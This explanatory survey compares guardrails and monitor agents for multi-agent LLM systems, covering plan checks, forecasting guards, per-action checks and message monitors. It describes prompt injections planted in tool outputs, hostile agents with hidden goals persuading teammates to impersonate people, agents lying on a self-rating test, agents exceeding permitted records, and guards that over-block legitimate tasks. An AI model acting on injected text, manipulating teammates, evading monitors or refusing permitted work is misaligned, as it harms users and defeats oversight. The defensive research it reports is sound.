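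A harder test used plans for two kinds of team, modelled on the frameworks MetaGPT and AutoGen. In one, each agent passes its work to the next, and in the other, expert agents advise a director. Human experts, rather than a language model, edited safe plans into harmful ones, giving 50 harmful and 50 harmless plans for each kind of team. With the adapter, more than 90% of Safiron's verdicts were still correct. This result is encouraging, but 100 plans for each kind of team is a small sample.

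Risky plans also make up a far smaller share of real workloads than of the benchmark. If 10 plans in 1,000 were risky, a guard with Safiron's error rates would catch nearly all 10, but it would also block about 66 harmless ones. That may be tolerable if each block only triggers an automatic revision, but a person who had to review all the blocked plans would soon get used to approving them.

### Guards that forecast consequences

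Safiron checks the steps as written for risk. Some other guards try to predict whether steps that look acceptable now will lead to harm later. A plan check needs the same judgement, though these guards usually run while the agents work rather than once at the start.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), first released as Pro2Guard, makes this estimate with a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Its main example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and fetching a parcel from the porch are each harmless alone, but doing both can start a fire.

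First, an expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is a state. The system then records runs and counts how often one state follows another. In the stove example, when the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off, it turned the stove on next in 31 of 184 transitions, or about 17%. To avoid treating a rare transition as impossible, the system adds one to the count of every transition that the expert's rules permit.

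Let *p(s)* be the probability that a run now in state *s* never becomes unsafe. It is 0 in an unsafe state and 1 in any state from which the run can't reach one. For every other state, it is the average over the possible next states, weighted by how likely each one is:

*p(s)* = Σ *P(s′ | s)* × *p(s′)*

The guard intervenes when *p(s)* drops below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and an estimated *p(s)* of 0.86, it adds the rule, the current state and the risky transition to the agent's prompt as a warning. It can also stop the run.

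| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the run | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

In simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, warning the agent removed about two-thirds of the unsafe outcomes and preserved about 80% of the original completion rate. Stopping the agent was safer, but it prevented it from completing most tasks.

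Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the method on driving software that contains no language model. It warned of violations up to 38.7 seconds ahead, but only at a threshold that raised false alarms in every safe test run. At the one threshold with no false alarms, the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead. The researchers learned each model from 30 runs, but a formal guarantee for the household tasks would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Even that guarantee would cover only the facts the expert chose. In the office task, if the expert's list left out whether a recipient works for the company, the method could never warn about an email to a stranger.

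A language model can forecast without such a list. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, trained a guard called Vanguard to write a short prediction of how the run will continue, then give a verdict that considers it. They simulated runs with harmful users, hostile content and unintended errors by agents, cut them off at key decisions, and had GPT-5.5 label each partial run, which gave 75,180 examples. During training, they rewarded forecasts equally for matching what happened next and for leading to correct verdicts.

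In AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, Vanguard cut the attack success rate from 16.6% to 5.4%, with utility at 68.0%. In LPS-Bench, which tests long computer tasks, the rate fell from 84.2% to 7.5%. The forecast helped. When the same model gave its verdict without writing a forecast first, the average attack success rate on three benchmarks rose from 7.2% to 12.3%, and utility in AgentDojo dropped to 55.7%. But Xiong and colleagues report utility only for AgentDojo, so the guard may also have blocked legitimate tasks in LPS-Bench, where the attack success rate fell much further.

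### When forecasts don't make agents safer

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (November 2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested whether forecasts are responsible for such gains. They ran four models in two environments, one for office-style digital workflows and one for household tasks. Each model worked under three conditions: no forecast, a forecasting tool it could choose to consult, and a guard that checked eligible actions and blocked those with a bad forecast. In the main comparison, the same model acted and made the forecasts.

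| Acting model | Workflow safety score: none / optional / enforced | Workflow completion score: none / enforced | Household tasks completed safely: none / enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 26.0% |

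Optional forecasts made little consistent difference. Enforced forecasts raised the workflow safety score for all four models, but in the household tasks only Gemini completed more tasks safely. Small differences mean little here, since Qwen's workflow safety score with no forecast was 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in three separate sets of runs. Enforcement used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) in the workflows and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks.

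The forecasts often missed risks. Most actions in the recorded runs were safe, so a model could have high accuracy and still miss many of the dangerous ones. Several models caught a much smaller share of the risks when they had to predict beyond the current action.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced the forecast's explanation with irrelevant text but kept its decision to allow or block. Qwen's safety score rose by another 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. When they reversed the forecasts, so that the guard blocked what it should have allowed and allowed what it should have blocked, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so much of the safety gain can come from blocking itself, whether or not the agent learns anything from the forecast.

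This doesn't refute *JANUS*, because Zhao and colleagues didn't test Vanguard, and the models they used hadn't been trained to forecast risk as Vanguard was. But a lower attack success rate alone doesn't show that a guard has predicted the future correctly.

### The argument for plan checks in four premises

The case for checking plans depends on four premises:

1. The harm is visible in the plan.
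2. The guard recognises it.
3. The workers do what the guard approved.
4. The planner replaces a rejected plan with a safer one, not a reworded one.

A guard can see harm in a plan only if the plan is detailed enough to show it. Huang and colleagues test plans made of tool calls, while Magentic-One's planner writes a loose outline in plain language. A step such as "email the summary to the auditor" doesn't give the address, so a guard can't find a wrong one. A guard also can't find an instruction hidden in a database that no agent has opened. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for single steps, notes that AuraGen's training examples don't model what the agent observes after each action.

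An experiment in *JANUS* gives a rough idea of how much evidence appears only later in a run. With Vanguard in place, the average attack success rate on three benchmarks was 28.0% when it could read only the first quarter of each run, 17.5% with the first half and 7.2% with everything up to the current step. On LPS-Bench, where the danger often depends on later context, the rate with the first quarter was 49.8%. A plan differs from the first quarter of a run because it also describes later steps, but it contains none of their results.

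A plan check should be good at catching plans whose steps are harmless individually but harmful together. For example, two emails could together reveal a manager's salary if one gives a department's total pay and the other gives the total without managers. A guard that reads the whole plan can consider both emails together, which a guard that judges each email separately cannot do. But the pair reveals a salary only if the department has a single manager, and the plan doesn't include that fact. The guard would need access to the database, which does, or a general rule against sending overlapping totals.

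The relevant history can also come from outside the current task. In an example from *JANUS*, an agent sets up a graphics program that needs a particular driver, and later plans to update that driver for a different job. The update looks routine, but it would break the earlier setup. A plan check that receives only the new request and plan cannot detect the conflict.

Safiron provides the best evidence here that a guard can recognise visible harm. It caught 97% of risky plans in its own benchmark and gave mostly correct verdicts on plans that people had altered. But someone had deliberately inserted the risk in all of these plans. A planner that drops the word "only" from a request for totals creates a less conspicuous problem, which the guard must compare the plan closely with the request to find. Safiron's published scores also combine the four kinds of insertion, so they don't show how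 well it handles harm spread over several steps.

Workers don't always do what the guard approved. Arora and colleagues found that Magentic-One's Orchestrator delegates from its plan without reconsidering whether the goal is harmful, while Magentic-One's designers describe the plan as a hint. Both can be true, because the agents may keep the goal but improvise the details, even though a plan check approves those details too.

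When the planner revises a plan midway, the harness has to send the new plan to the guard, along with a record of what the agents have already done. Suppose the guard approves a plan to email the department totals to one person, but the mail tool rejects the attachment. The planner then writes a new plan to upload the file to a sharing site and post the link in a company channel. The original approval doesn't cover this, because many more people could now open the file. The guard also needs the record, because without it a step such as "share the file from step 2" looks harmless even if step 2 fetched individual salaries. If a worker improvises without changing the written plan, no plan check will run, so the system also needs a check on the action.

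The evidence on what happens after a rejection is mixed. ProbGuard's warnings led agents to behave more safely in household tasks. In Zhao and colleagues' digital workflows, agents that chose to consult a forecast changed their next action in 88% to 95% of cases, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was between 0% and 20%, depending on the model. These agents revised single actions and could ignore the forecast, so the figures may not apply to planners that must pass a guard. Huang and colleagues scored verdicts on finished plans, not the revisions that follow.

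Repeated attempts also give a harmful plan more chances to pass the guard. If a guard misses a share *m* of risky plans and judges each reworded version independently, the chance that at least one of *k* versions passes is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*. With Safiron's miss rate of 2.7%, that is about 13% after five versions. The real figure would be lower if the guard tends to give the same verdict on reworded versions of a plan, and higher if the planner uses the guard's explanations to find wording that passes. A developer can reduce this risk by capping the number of revisions, showing the guard the versions it has already rejected, and passing the case to a person when the cap is reached.

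## Checking each action before it runs

An action check reviews a single tool call just before it runs. The harness holds the call, sends it to a guard and runs it only if the guard allows it. By then the agent has filled in the arguments and earlier calls have returned results, so the guard can examine details that didn't exist when the planner wrote its plan. In the office task, these include the recipient's address, the text of the email and the database rows it draws on.

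*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives its guard the proposed call, the user's request, every earlier action with its result, and the tool descriptions when available. Guards for agents that operate a desktop also need the current screen, because the same clicks can be safe in one state and harmful in another. In one *OSGuard* task, the user asks an agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser. The researchers added other sites to the history, so an agent that deletes everything completes the task but also destroys records it should have kept.

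### GuardAgent writes code for each check

An early design came from Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GuardAgent*. One of their examples is a hospital agent that answers questions about intensive-care patients by querying ten databases. Under the hospital's rules, general administration staff may not see the laboratory database, but one of them asks for a patient's lab results. GuardAgent handles the request as follows:

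1. The developer has already given it the access rules, which the paper calls safety guard requests, and a description of the hospital agent.
2. It receives the user's role and question, along with the hospital agent's log, which contains the proposed query.
3. It retrieves similar past cases from its memory. It measures similarity by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another.
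4. With these cases as examples, a language model writes a plan for the check, such as listing the databases the query needs and comparing them with those the role may use.
5. The model turns the plan into code, which can call functions that the developer has supplied.
6. The code runs and finds that the laboratory database is off limits to this user. GuardAgent denies the action and names the database.

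The language model writes the test as code, and the code's output determines whether the action passes. A person can read the code, and it gives the same result each time it runs on the same input. The code can still be wrong if the model misread the rule when writing it.

GuardAgent's verdicts were more than 98% accurate on 316 hospital examples and more than 83% accurate on 200 web tasks. The web tasks had six rules, one of which barred users without a driving licence from renting a car. Accuracy was probably higher on the hospital examples because comparing database names with a list takes less judgement than deciding which rules apply to a web task. Both tests gave the guard every fact it needed, such as the user's role or age. In the office task, access rules can't determine which of two colleagues with the same surname the user meant, so this kind of check would miss the mix-up.

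### ShieldAgent turns policy documents into rules

GuardAgent's developer has to supply the rules, but *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) extracts its rules from documents such as company handbooks or the EU AI Act. GPT-4o first splits a document into separate policies, each with its definitions, its scope and a reference to the original text. It then translates each policy into linear temporal logic, a formal language that can express conditions over time, such as "always" and "eventually".

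Each rule combines true-or-false statements, some about an action ("the agent sends an email") and others about the situation ("the attachment contains salaries"). GPT-4o then alternates between making vague rules more precise and merging duplicates, and human experts can correct the result. Finally, the system groups the rules by action, so it checks a proposed email only against the rules about emails.

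When the protected agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent uses tools and code to find out which statements are true. It then compares acting with not acting. Each rule has a weight, which the system learns from real or simulated runs, and the probability of each option depends on the rules it satisfies:

*P*(option) = exp(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies) / *Z*

*Z* makes the two probabilities add up to 1. ShieldAgent allows the action if *P*(act) − *P*(don't act) is at least *ε*, a threshold the user sets.

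Suppose sending an email would break one rule with a weight of 2, and not sending it would break none. The probabilities are about 0.12 for sending and 0.88 for not sending, so the difference is −0.76. With a threshold of −0.1, ShieldAgent blocks the email. If the email broke no rules, the difference would be 0 and ShieldAgent would allow it.

Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and treating them all as absolute would block too many legitimate actions. But weighting can also let real violations through. If the broken rule had a weight of only 0.1, the difference would be −0.05 and the email would go out. A developer who wants a rule to hold without exception has to enforce it separately, for example in AgentSpec, a language for writing such rules by hand.

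On the researchers' own benchmark of web agents under attack, ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the violated rules and had a false positive rate of 4.8%. It used 64.7% fewer queries to commercial models and 58.2% less time. These scores don't measure how complete the rules are. If GPT-4o overlooks a policy in the document, ShieldAgent has no rule for it.

### Guards trained on single steps

Other guards are trained on labelled examples. Mou and colleagues collected runs from four existing safety datasets and labelled each tool call safe, controversial or unsafe. They used roughly 2,200 of these steps to train TS-Guard, a model with about 7 billion parameters. It writes a short analysis, then judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is linked to an attack, and whether the call is safe. The training reward starts at 1 and drops by a third for each wrong judgment. For example,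 if the guard's only mistake is to miss the injection behind an unsafe email, the reward is two-thirds.

With controversial calls counted as unsafe, TS-Guard classified 84.8% of calls correctly in AgentHarm, 91.7% in AgentDojo and 95.0% in Agent Security Bench. The last score may be inflated, because some of the training examples came from other parts of the same benchmark. GPT-4o caught every unsafe call in AgentDojo, but its accuracy of 55.7% implies that it also flagged about 62% of the safe ones. Safiron caught 97% of the risky plans in its own benchmark but only 32% to 56% of the unsafe calls in these three tests, so skill at judging plans doesn't automatically carry over to single actions.

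A guard can learn to react to a suspicious context instead of a dangerous action. *StepGuard* addresses this by generating runs that are identical up to one risky step. In the office task, the database returns a planted instruction to send the records to a stranger. In one version the agent obeys, in another it refuses, and in a third it ignores the instruction and finishes the user's task safely. Only the agent's response distinguishes the safe versions from the unsafe one. The generator also writes harmless runs that use the same tools, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat the mail tool itself as a warning sign.

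After a first stage of training on such examples, the guard judged 91.1% of unsafe examples correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. The second stage used GRPO, the method that also trained Safiron, but gave more weight to whichever group, safe or unsafe, currently had the lower accuracy. After this stage, the guard judged 86.4% of unsafe examples and 78.4% of safe ones correctly. In AgentDojo, utility was 90.7% with the modified GRPO and 85.3% with ordinary GRPO, while the attack success rates were 1.2% and 0.9%.

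The next table shows how the guards performed with the same agent, built on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AgentDyn is a prompt injection test with more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo.

| Guard | AgentDojo: attack success / utility | AgentDyn: attack success / utility | AgentHarm: harmful-task score / harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% / 89.7% | 21.2% / 73.3% | 22.8% / 70.9% |
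| Qwen3-4B, without guard training | 12.3% / 93.0% | 15.7% / 70.0% | 14.0% / 67.3% |
| TS-Guard | 6.2% / 92.8% | 13.8% / 70.0% | 5.4% / 58.4% |
| StepGuard | 1.2% / 90.7% | 9.3% / 66.7% | 3.4% / 52.8% |
| ShieldAgent-THU (unrelated to ShieldAgent) | 18.1% / 85.3% | 20.0% / 70.0% | 1.3% / 18.7% |

StepGuard stopped most injections in AgentDojo without reducing utility. In AgentHarm, where the user makes the harmful request, it also kept the agent from completing about a quarter of the harmless tasks that it completed without the guard. According to the paper, the tests don't cover interactions between several agents, longer workflows or attackers who adapt to the guard. The scores are therefore weaker evidence about a team like the one in the office task than about a single agent.

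### What happens after a block

A small error rate adds up when a guard checks every call. In *StepGuard*'s tests, TS-Guard correctly passed 94.4% of safe examples. If its errors were independent, a run of 20 safe calls would have a 68% chance of at least one false alarm. Real errors probably cluster, so the figure may be lower, but a harness that stopped each run at the first alarm would still lose a lot of legitimate work.

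Mou and colleagues compared ending the run with returning feedback to the agent. With GPT-4o as the agent and no guard, AgentDojo's attacks succeeded 56.2% of the time and utility was 26.9%. Adding TS-Guard to LlamaFirewall, a framework that ends the run when it detects an attack, reduced the attack success rate to 1.0% but also reduced utility to 20.8%. When the harness instead returned TS-Guard's analysis to the agent, the attack success rate was 1.2% and utility rose to 42.8%. An injection can distract an agent from the user's task, and the feedback probably helped the agent return to it.

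In a test with another agent, attacks succeeded 26.0% of the time when TS-Guard's feedback contained only the safety rating and 7.0% of the time when it contained the full analysis.

Feedback can't help if the guard doesn't detect the danger. In *OSGuard*, the best guard, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, put 79.9% of single actions in the right category (allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe). It correctly classified every action from ordinary runs, but only 50% of actions from runs where the researchers had added a hazard to the computer's state, as in the YouTube task.

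The researchers then used it to guard an agent through 45 tasks with such hazards. Unsafe completions fell only from 17 tasks (37.8%) to 15 (33.3%), and safe completions stayed at 62.2%. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that would have ended safely. With so few tasks, the size of the effect is uncertain. The guard often misjudged the relevant state even though it had access to it, so giving a guard more information won't fix every miss.

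### GuardianAgentBench and everyday mistakes

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents use tools in 580 scenarios, only some of which involve attacks. The scenarios cover customer service, email, calendars, finance, business intelligence and internal company knowledge. In 182 of them, the researchers altered a tool's output so that it reported an error, omitted some data, buried the answer in a long text, gave several plausible matches or included a prompt injection.

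Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the scenarios, and at least two people approved each one. The same model then judged whether the agent made the right calls and gave the right answer. Its judgements matched human judgements in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

Naik and colleagues ran six models on three production frameworks, LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.5 on Vectara, scored 74.8 out of 100 overall, and the worst scored 63.0. Changing the framework usually changed the score by only a few points. Tasks with longer chains of dependent steps were harder. Claude Opus 4.5's average fell from 82.3 on tasks that needed one round of calls to 51.2 on tasks that needed seven.

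| Type of failure | Share of each model's failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a required call | 35.5–57.2% | Creating an event without checking for conflicts |
| Repeating a call | 20.2–32.2% | Trying the same unsuitable tool again |
| Choosing the wrong tool | 12.5–25.3% | Looking for free slots instead of conflicts |
| Wrong or missing arguments | 4.5–16.6% | Writing a date in the wrong format |
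| Calling tools in the wrong order | 0.6–4.4% | Cancelling an order before checking whether it is eligible |

The researchers then added three guardrails to LlamaIndex. One validates the arguments of a call, one looks for required tools the agent has skipped, and one looks for irrelevant or redundant calls. All three review each proposed step at the same time. If any finds a problem, the agent gets up to two retries before the harness alerts a person.

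Without the guardrails, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 429 scenarios on LlamaIndex and failed 151. With them, it passed 30 of the 151 (19.9%) and still failed the other 121. The guardrails wrongly blocked two of the 429 scenarios it had passed (0.5%).

Across the six models, the guardrails raised the overall score by 2.8 to 7.7 points. The paper's introduction describes these as gains over adding safety instructions to the agent's prompt, but its results section reports them as gains over no defence. Compared with the safety instructions, the guardrails scored 5.3 points higher for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 2.2 points higher for DeepSeek-V3.2, which had already gained 5.5 points from the instructions alone.

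Seven of the eight authors work for Vectara, which sells the top-scoring framework in the test. This matters less for the guardrail results, which came from another framework, LlamaIndex. A bigger concern is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios, powered all three guardrails and judged the outcomes. A guard and a judge that use the same model may make the same mistakes, which could make the measured recovery rate too high.

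### Checking only before the final reply

The AgentDoG models judge whole runs rather than single calls. In *StepGuard*'s tests, a version of the first AgentDoG averaged 74.1% accuracy on completed runs but 52.5% on single actions, where it flagged most safe ones. In *AgentDoG 1.5*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use the newer model as a live guardrail that runs once, just before the agent's final reply. The harness collects the messages, tool calls and results, and AgentDoG 1.5 uses them to decide whether the user receives the reply.

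They give two practical reasons for waiting until just before the final reply to check the agent's actions. Long tasks can involve hundreds of tool calls, so checking each one would slow the agent down. Agent frameworks differ in where they let developers insert a check, but the common ones all allow it before the final reply. A judge that reads the whole run can also detect patterns that no single call reveals.

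The speed argument for a single final check is weaker for short tasks. StepGuard took about 0.6 seconds per call in AgentDojo, or 2.5 seconds per task, which was 7% of the total time. The published speed and answer length of the 4-billion-parameter AgentDoG 1.5 imply that it needed roughly eight to ten seconds for its one verdict. The two teams measured speed separately, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a single final check saves time only when a task has more than about a dozen calls.

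With the same 4-billion-parameter model, the final check reduced unsafe replies from 9 of 16 to 3 of 16 in ClawSafety, from 109 of 260 to 70 of 260 in part of AgentHazard, and from 33 of 35 to 15 of 35 in CIK-Bench. But the researchers included only cases in which blocking the reply could still prevent the harm. They kept just 35 cases from CIK-Bench because many of its attacks do their damage earlier. They acknowledge that the method can't undo such damage, and they recommend adding checks on selected tool calls and human approval for risky actions.

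The value of checking each action before it runs depends on how often agents break rules during a run. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, built HarnessAudit to investigate this. It records every tool call, file or record access, and message between agents. It compares these with hidden rules only after the run ends, so it is an audit rather than a guardrail. Its 210 tasks are ordinary requests in areas such as finance and healthcare, and extra tests add injections and tool errors.

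Liu, Guo and colleagues report that many violations happen partway through a run, even when the final answer is correct and harmless. In OpenClaw, a popular agent harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.74 for completing tasks but only 0.17 for staying within the permitted files and records, where 1 would mean no violations. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.56 for completing tasks and 0.71 for staying within bounds. A check at the end of a run is too late to prevent these violations, because the agent has already opened the forbidden record.

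Teams scored lower than single agents on both permitted tool use (0.64 versus 0.91) and permitted files and records (0.63 versus 0.85). Agents in teams also tended to share too much with colleagues they were allowed to contact, so their messages need checking.

Agents often chose a reasonable tool but used it on the wrong record. An action check could stop this, but it needs information about which records the task permits. The audit had that information because the researchers wrote it into every task, with an average of 55 entries per task on which roles could use which tools. In a real office, someone would have to write and update similar permissions, or the guard would have to infer them from the user's request.

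### When the agent never proposes a required action

A filter that checks proposed actions cannot catch a required action that no agent proposes. Suppose the user in the office task also asks the agents to close the temporary access to the salary database once the totals have been sent. The database agent fetches the totals, the mail agent sends them to the right person, and the planner reports that the job is done, but no agent proposes closing the access. Every call was legitimate, so the filter blocks nothing and the access stays open.

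A missing step is easier to catch when another action depends on it. If an agent tries to create a calendar event without checking for conflicts, the guard can hold that call until the check appears in the log. The second guardrail in GuardianAgentBench can do this, but it runs only when the agent proposes a call. In the office task, no call follows the omission, so it never runs. Missing calls were the most common failure for every model in that benchmark, but Naik and colleagues don't say how many of the 30 recovered scenarios involved one.

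To catch the open access, the harness has to run a check when the planner tries to finish. That is too late for many other failures, but here the access can still be closed. If the agents stall before trying to finish, only a timer can start the check. A rule such as "the access must eventually be closed" also needs a deadline, because without one the agents could always close it later and so never break the rule.

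The check also needs a list of what the task requires. The approved plan is a convenient source, but if the planner left out the instruction to close the access, comparing against the plan won't reveal the omission. The check therefore also needs the user's original request and any relevant policies. It must also drop requirements that no longer apply. For example, if the database query fails, there are no totals to send, so the check shouldn't require the email.

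Requiring a particular tool call can cause false blocks, because there may be several ways to do the same thing. Naik and colleagues avoided this by excluding scenarios with more than one equally valid route, but a developer can't exclude such scenarios from real work. Checking the result is safer. HarnessAudit's checkpoints can use the state of the environment as evidence, as well as the log. In the office task, the check would look at the database's permissions, so it would also catch the case where an agent tried to close the access but the call failed.

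If the check finds that the access is still open, the harness must make the planner finish the job, close the access itself or alert a person, because withholding the final reply won't close it. The harness also needs a record of what every agent has done, since a guard that monitors only the mail agent can't detect whether the database agent has already closed the access.

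## Safety agents that watch the other agents

A guard that checks one agent's actions can't follow how a mistake or an attack moves through the team. In the office task, an email may look routine to a guard on the mail tool because the planner ordered it, even if the planner was acting on a false report from the database agent. A safety agent that reads the messages between all the agents is more likely to notice the problem.

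Monitors take several forms. A reviewer's only job is to check what the other agents send, and it can veto or correct it. A challenger does ordinary work on the team but is also instructed to question the other agents. A detector looks for messages that don't fit the pattern of the team's work. Some detectors are small neural networks, so they are guardrails but not, strictly speaking, safety agents.

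Several of these systems have similar names. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) tests a reviewer called a Guardian Agent, and *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) presents a detector. Neither the reviewer nor the detector is related to GuardAgent, by Xiang and colleagues, which writes code to check actions, or to GuardianAgentBench, by Naik and colleagues, which tests tool use.

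### Early designs

*PsySafe* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) corrupted agents with prompts that described an immoral personality, placed either in the user's input or in an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that define its role. The corrupted agents gave dangerous answers even to harmless requests. Filters on the user's input, using GPT-4 and the safety classifier Llama Guard, did not detect the attack prompts effectively.

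Two safety agents worked better. A "police agent" supervised the team and pushed the others to reflect on what they were doing. A "doctor agent" treated agents that failed a psychological test, in which each agent rated itself on 12 dark traits before acting. Each trait scored 1, 5 or 9 points, so totals ran from 12 to 108. If an agent scored too high, the doctor rewrote its system prompt and the agent retook the test, until its score fell to the safe threshold of 20. Both methods reduced dangerous behaviour in experiments that mostly used GPT-3.5. But the doctor depends on honest answers, and an attacker who expected the test could tell the agent to give harmless ones.

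Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, measured how much damage one faulty agent does in different kinds of team. They made an agent faulty either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle errors or by altering its messages to the other agents. They tested six teams on programming, arithmetic, translation and judging text.

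Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next, by 10.5% in flat teams, where all the agents talk to each other, and by 5.5% in hierarchical teams. The researchers think hierarchical teams did better because the leader received several answers to the same problem, which made one agent's error easier to correct. The office team's leader, the planner, has only one database agent, so it has no second set of totals to compare. The 5.5% also doesn't cover a faulty leader, because the faulty agent was always a subordinate, such as a debater or a solver.

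Jen-tse Huang and colleagues then tried two defences. Challenger adds a line to every agent's profile telling it to question the messages it receives. Inspector is an extra agent that reviews and corrects messages. Together, they recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in two of the more vulnerable teams.

A later test by Zhou and colleagues was much less favourable. They tried each defence separately in debates where four agents answered the same question. In 12 of 18 combinations of model, question set and attack, debates with Challenger scored lower than debates with no defence. Debates with Inspector scored lower in nine. With GPT-4o and one hostile agent, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 70.2% with no defence, 45.2% with Challenger and 38.6% with Inspector.

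The wording of the prompts may be partly to blame, because the Challenger prompt in this test told each agent that a "vicious agent" was definitely present, which could lead it to reject correct answers. Challenger did help in all six mathematics comparisons, and Inspector helped in four, perhaps because an agent can check a calculation by repeating it. An agent relying only on its memory can't check another agent's factual claim in the same way.

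### BAD-ACTS and the Guardian Agent

BAD-ACTS, a benchmark by Nöther and colleagues, tests whether one hostile agent can get the other agents on its team to take harmful actions. Each of its five simulated teams has a different task: planning trips, acting as a personal assistant, writing financial articles, writing software or debating a question. Its core set contains 238 harmful actions of 17 kinds, including deleting files, impersonating someone, buying things without permission, inserting advertisements and refusing to serve the user. Language models proposed the actions, and the researchers checked and edited each one.

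For each test, the researchers gave one agent a hidden goal and told it to keep playing its normal role. They left out cases in which the hostile agent could achieve the goal itself, so it always had to persuade another agent. In one run, a hostile travel adviser gave ordinary tips for a trip to Saarbrücken for most of the conversation. It then asked the messaging agent to write to Leonardo DiCaprio in the style of Barack Obama, and the messaging agent sent the simulated email.

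Each agent took a turn as the hostile one, and an action counted as a success if it worked from at least one position. The attack success rates therefore apply to an attacker who holds the best position in the team. They ranged from 40.1% with Qwen3 to 81.7% with Llama 3.1 70B. Larger models were often easier to manipulate, with a rate of 75.5% for GPT-4.1 compared with 62.4% for GPT-4o-mini. All these models are old by now.

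Planners and other coordinators were the most effective attackers. Nöther and colleagues suggest that this is because other agents expect a coordinator to assign tasks, while a strange request from a weather agent stands out. A hierarchy that limits the damage from a faulty worker may therefore offer little protection against a hostile planner.

Hostile agents also succeeded more often than fixed commands in most cases. With Llama 3.1 70B, a command added to the user's request succeeded 64.1% of the time, and one hidden in a tool's output succeeded 30.9% of the time. The comparison probably overstates the hostile agent's advantage, because it could succeed from any of several positions. With Qwen3, all three attacks succeeded about 40% of the time.

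The Guardian Agent is a simple defence that intercepts every message between agents and answers with one word, "safe" or "unsafe". Its prompt tells it to answer "unsafe" only if it is absolutely sure. The harness ends the run if the answer is "unsafe". The table shows how often attacks succeeded without the guardian and the proportion by which the guardian reduced that rate.

| Team | How the agents communicate | GPT-4.1: attack success / reduction | Llama 3.1 70B: attack success / reduction |
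|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | Everyone with everyone | 82.3% / 33.4% | 90.5% / 57.3% |
| Personal assistant | Through a planner | 74.8% / 35.6% | 70.1% / 54.7% |
| Financial articles | Through a chief editor and an editor | 87.4% / 17.9% | 88.9% / 84.9% |
| Software | Through a "CEO" | 81.2% / 26.5% | 84.8% / 39.5% |
| Debate | In a fixed order | 51.9% / 19.1% | 74.1% / 33.3% |
| Overall | | 75.5% / 26.7% | 81.7% / 55.1% |

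The overall reduction was 62.8% with Mistral Nemo and 29.9% with Command-R. If these reductions apply to the original rates, about 55% of the attacks still succeeded with GPT-4.1, 37% with Llama, 34% with Command-R and 22% with Mistral Nemo. The attacker used the same model as the rest of the team, so the weak result with GPT-4.1 could mean that a more capable hostile agent hides its purpose better. Or GPT-4.1 may have taken the instruction to be absolutely sure more literally. The results fit either explanation.

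The guardian seems to interfere little with normal work. In 500 runs per team without an attacker, a language model rated the results 3.67 out of 5 with the guardian and 3.56 without it. A run that the guardian wrongly ended should score badly, so false blocks were probably rare, but Nöther and colleagues don't count them.

The guardian looks only for adversarial behavior. It isn't designed to catch an accidental error, such as the planner in the office task ignoring the user's request for totals only. Because the guardian's only response is to end the run, a hostile agent can also shut down the whole team by sending an obviously malicious message. Refusing to serve the user is one of the harms that BAD-ACTS lists.

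### Detectors that read the pattern of messages

GUARDIAN treats a conversation as a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Each node is one agent in one round, and each edge is a message that an agent reads from the previous round. BERT, a small, older language model, turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its content.

A neural network then compresses the graph and tries to reconstruct the latest round from the compressed version. It learns from the earlier rounds, without any labelled examples of attacks, by minimising a reconstruction error:

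error = *α* × (error in the replies) + (1 − *α*) × (error in the links)

Another training term controls how strongly the network compresses the graph. The number *α* balances content against structure, and values from 0.3 to 0.5 worked best. The network reconstructs typical replies well and unusual ones badly, so a large error marks an agent as anomalous. The system removes the agent with the largest error before the next round.

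In one example, four agents disagreed about a mathematics problem. GUARDIAN first removed the agent that the researchers had made hostile, then one that had hallucinated. The remaining two agreed on the correct answer.

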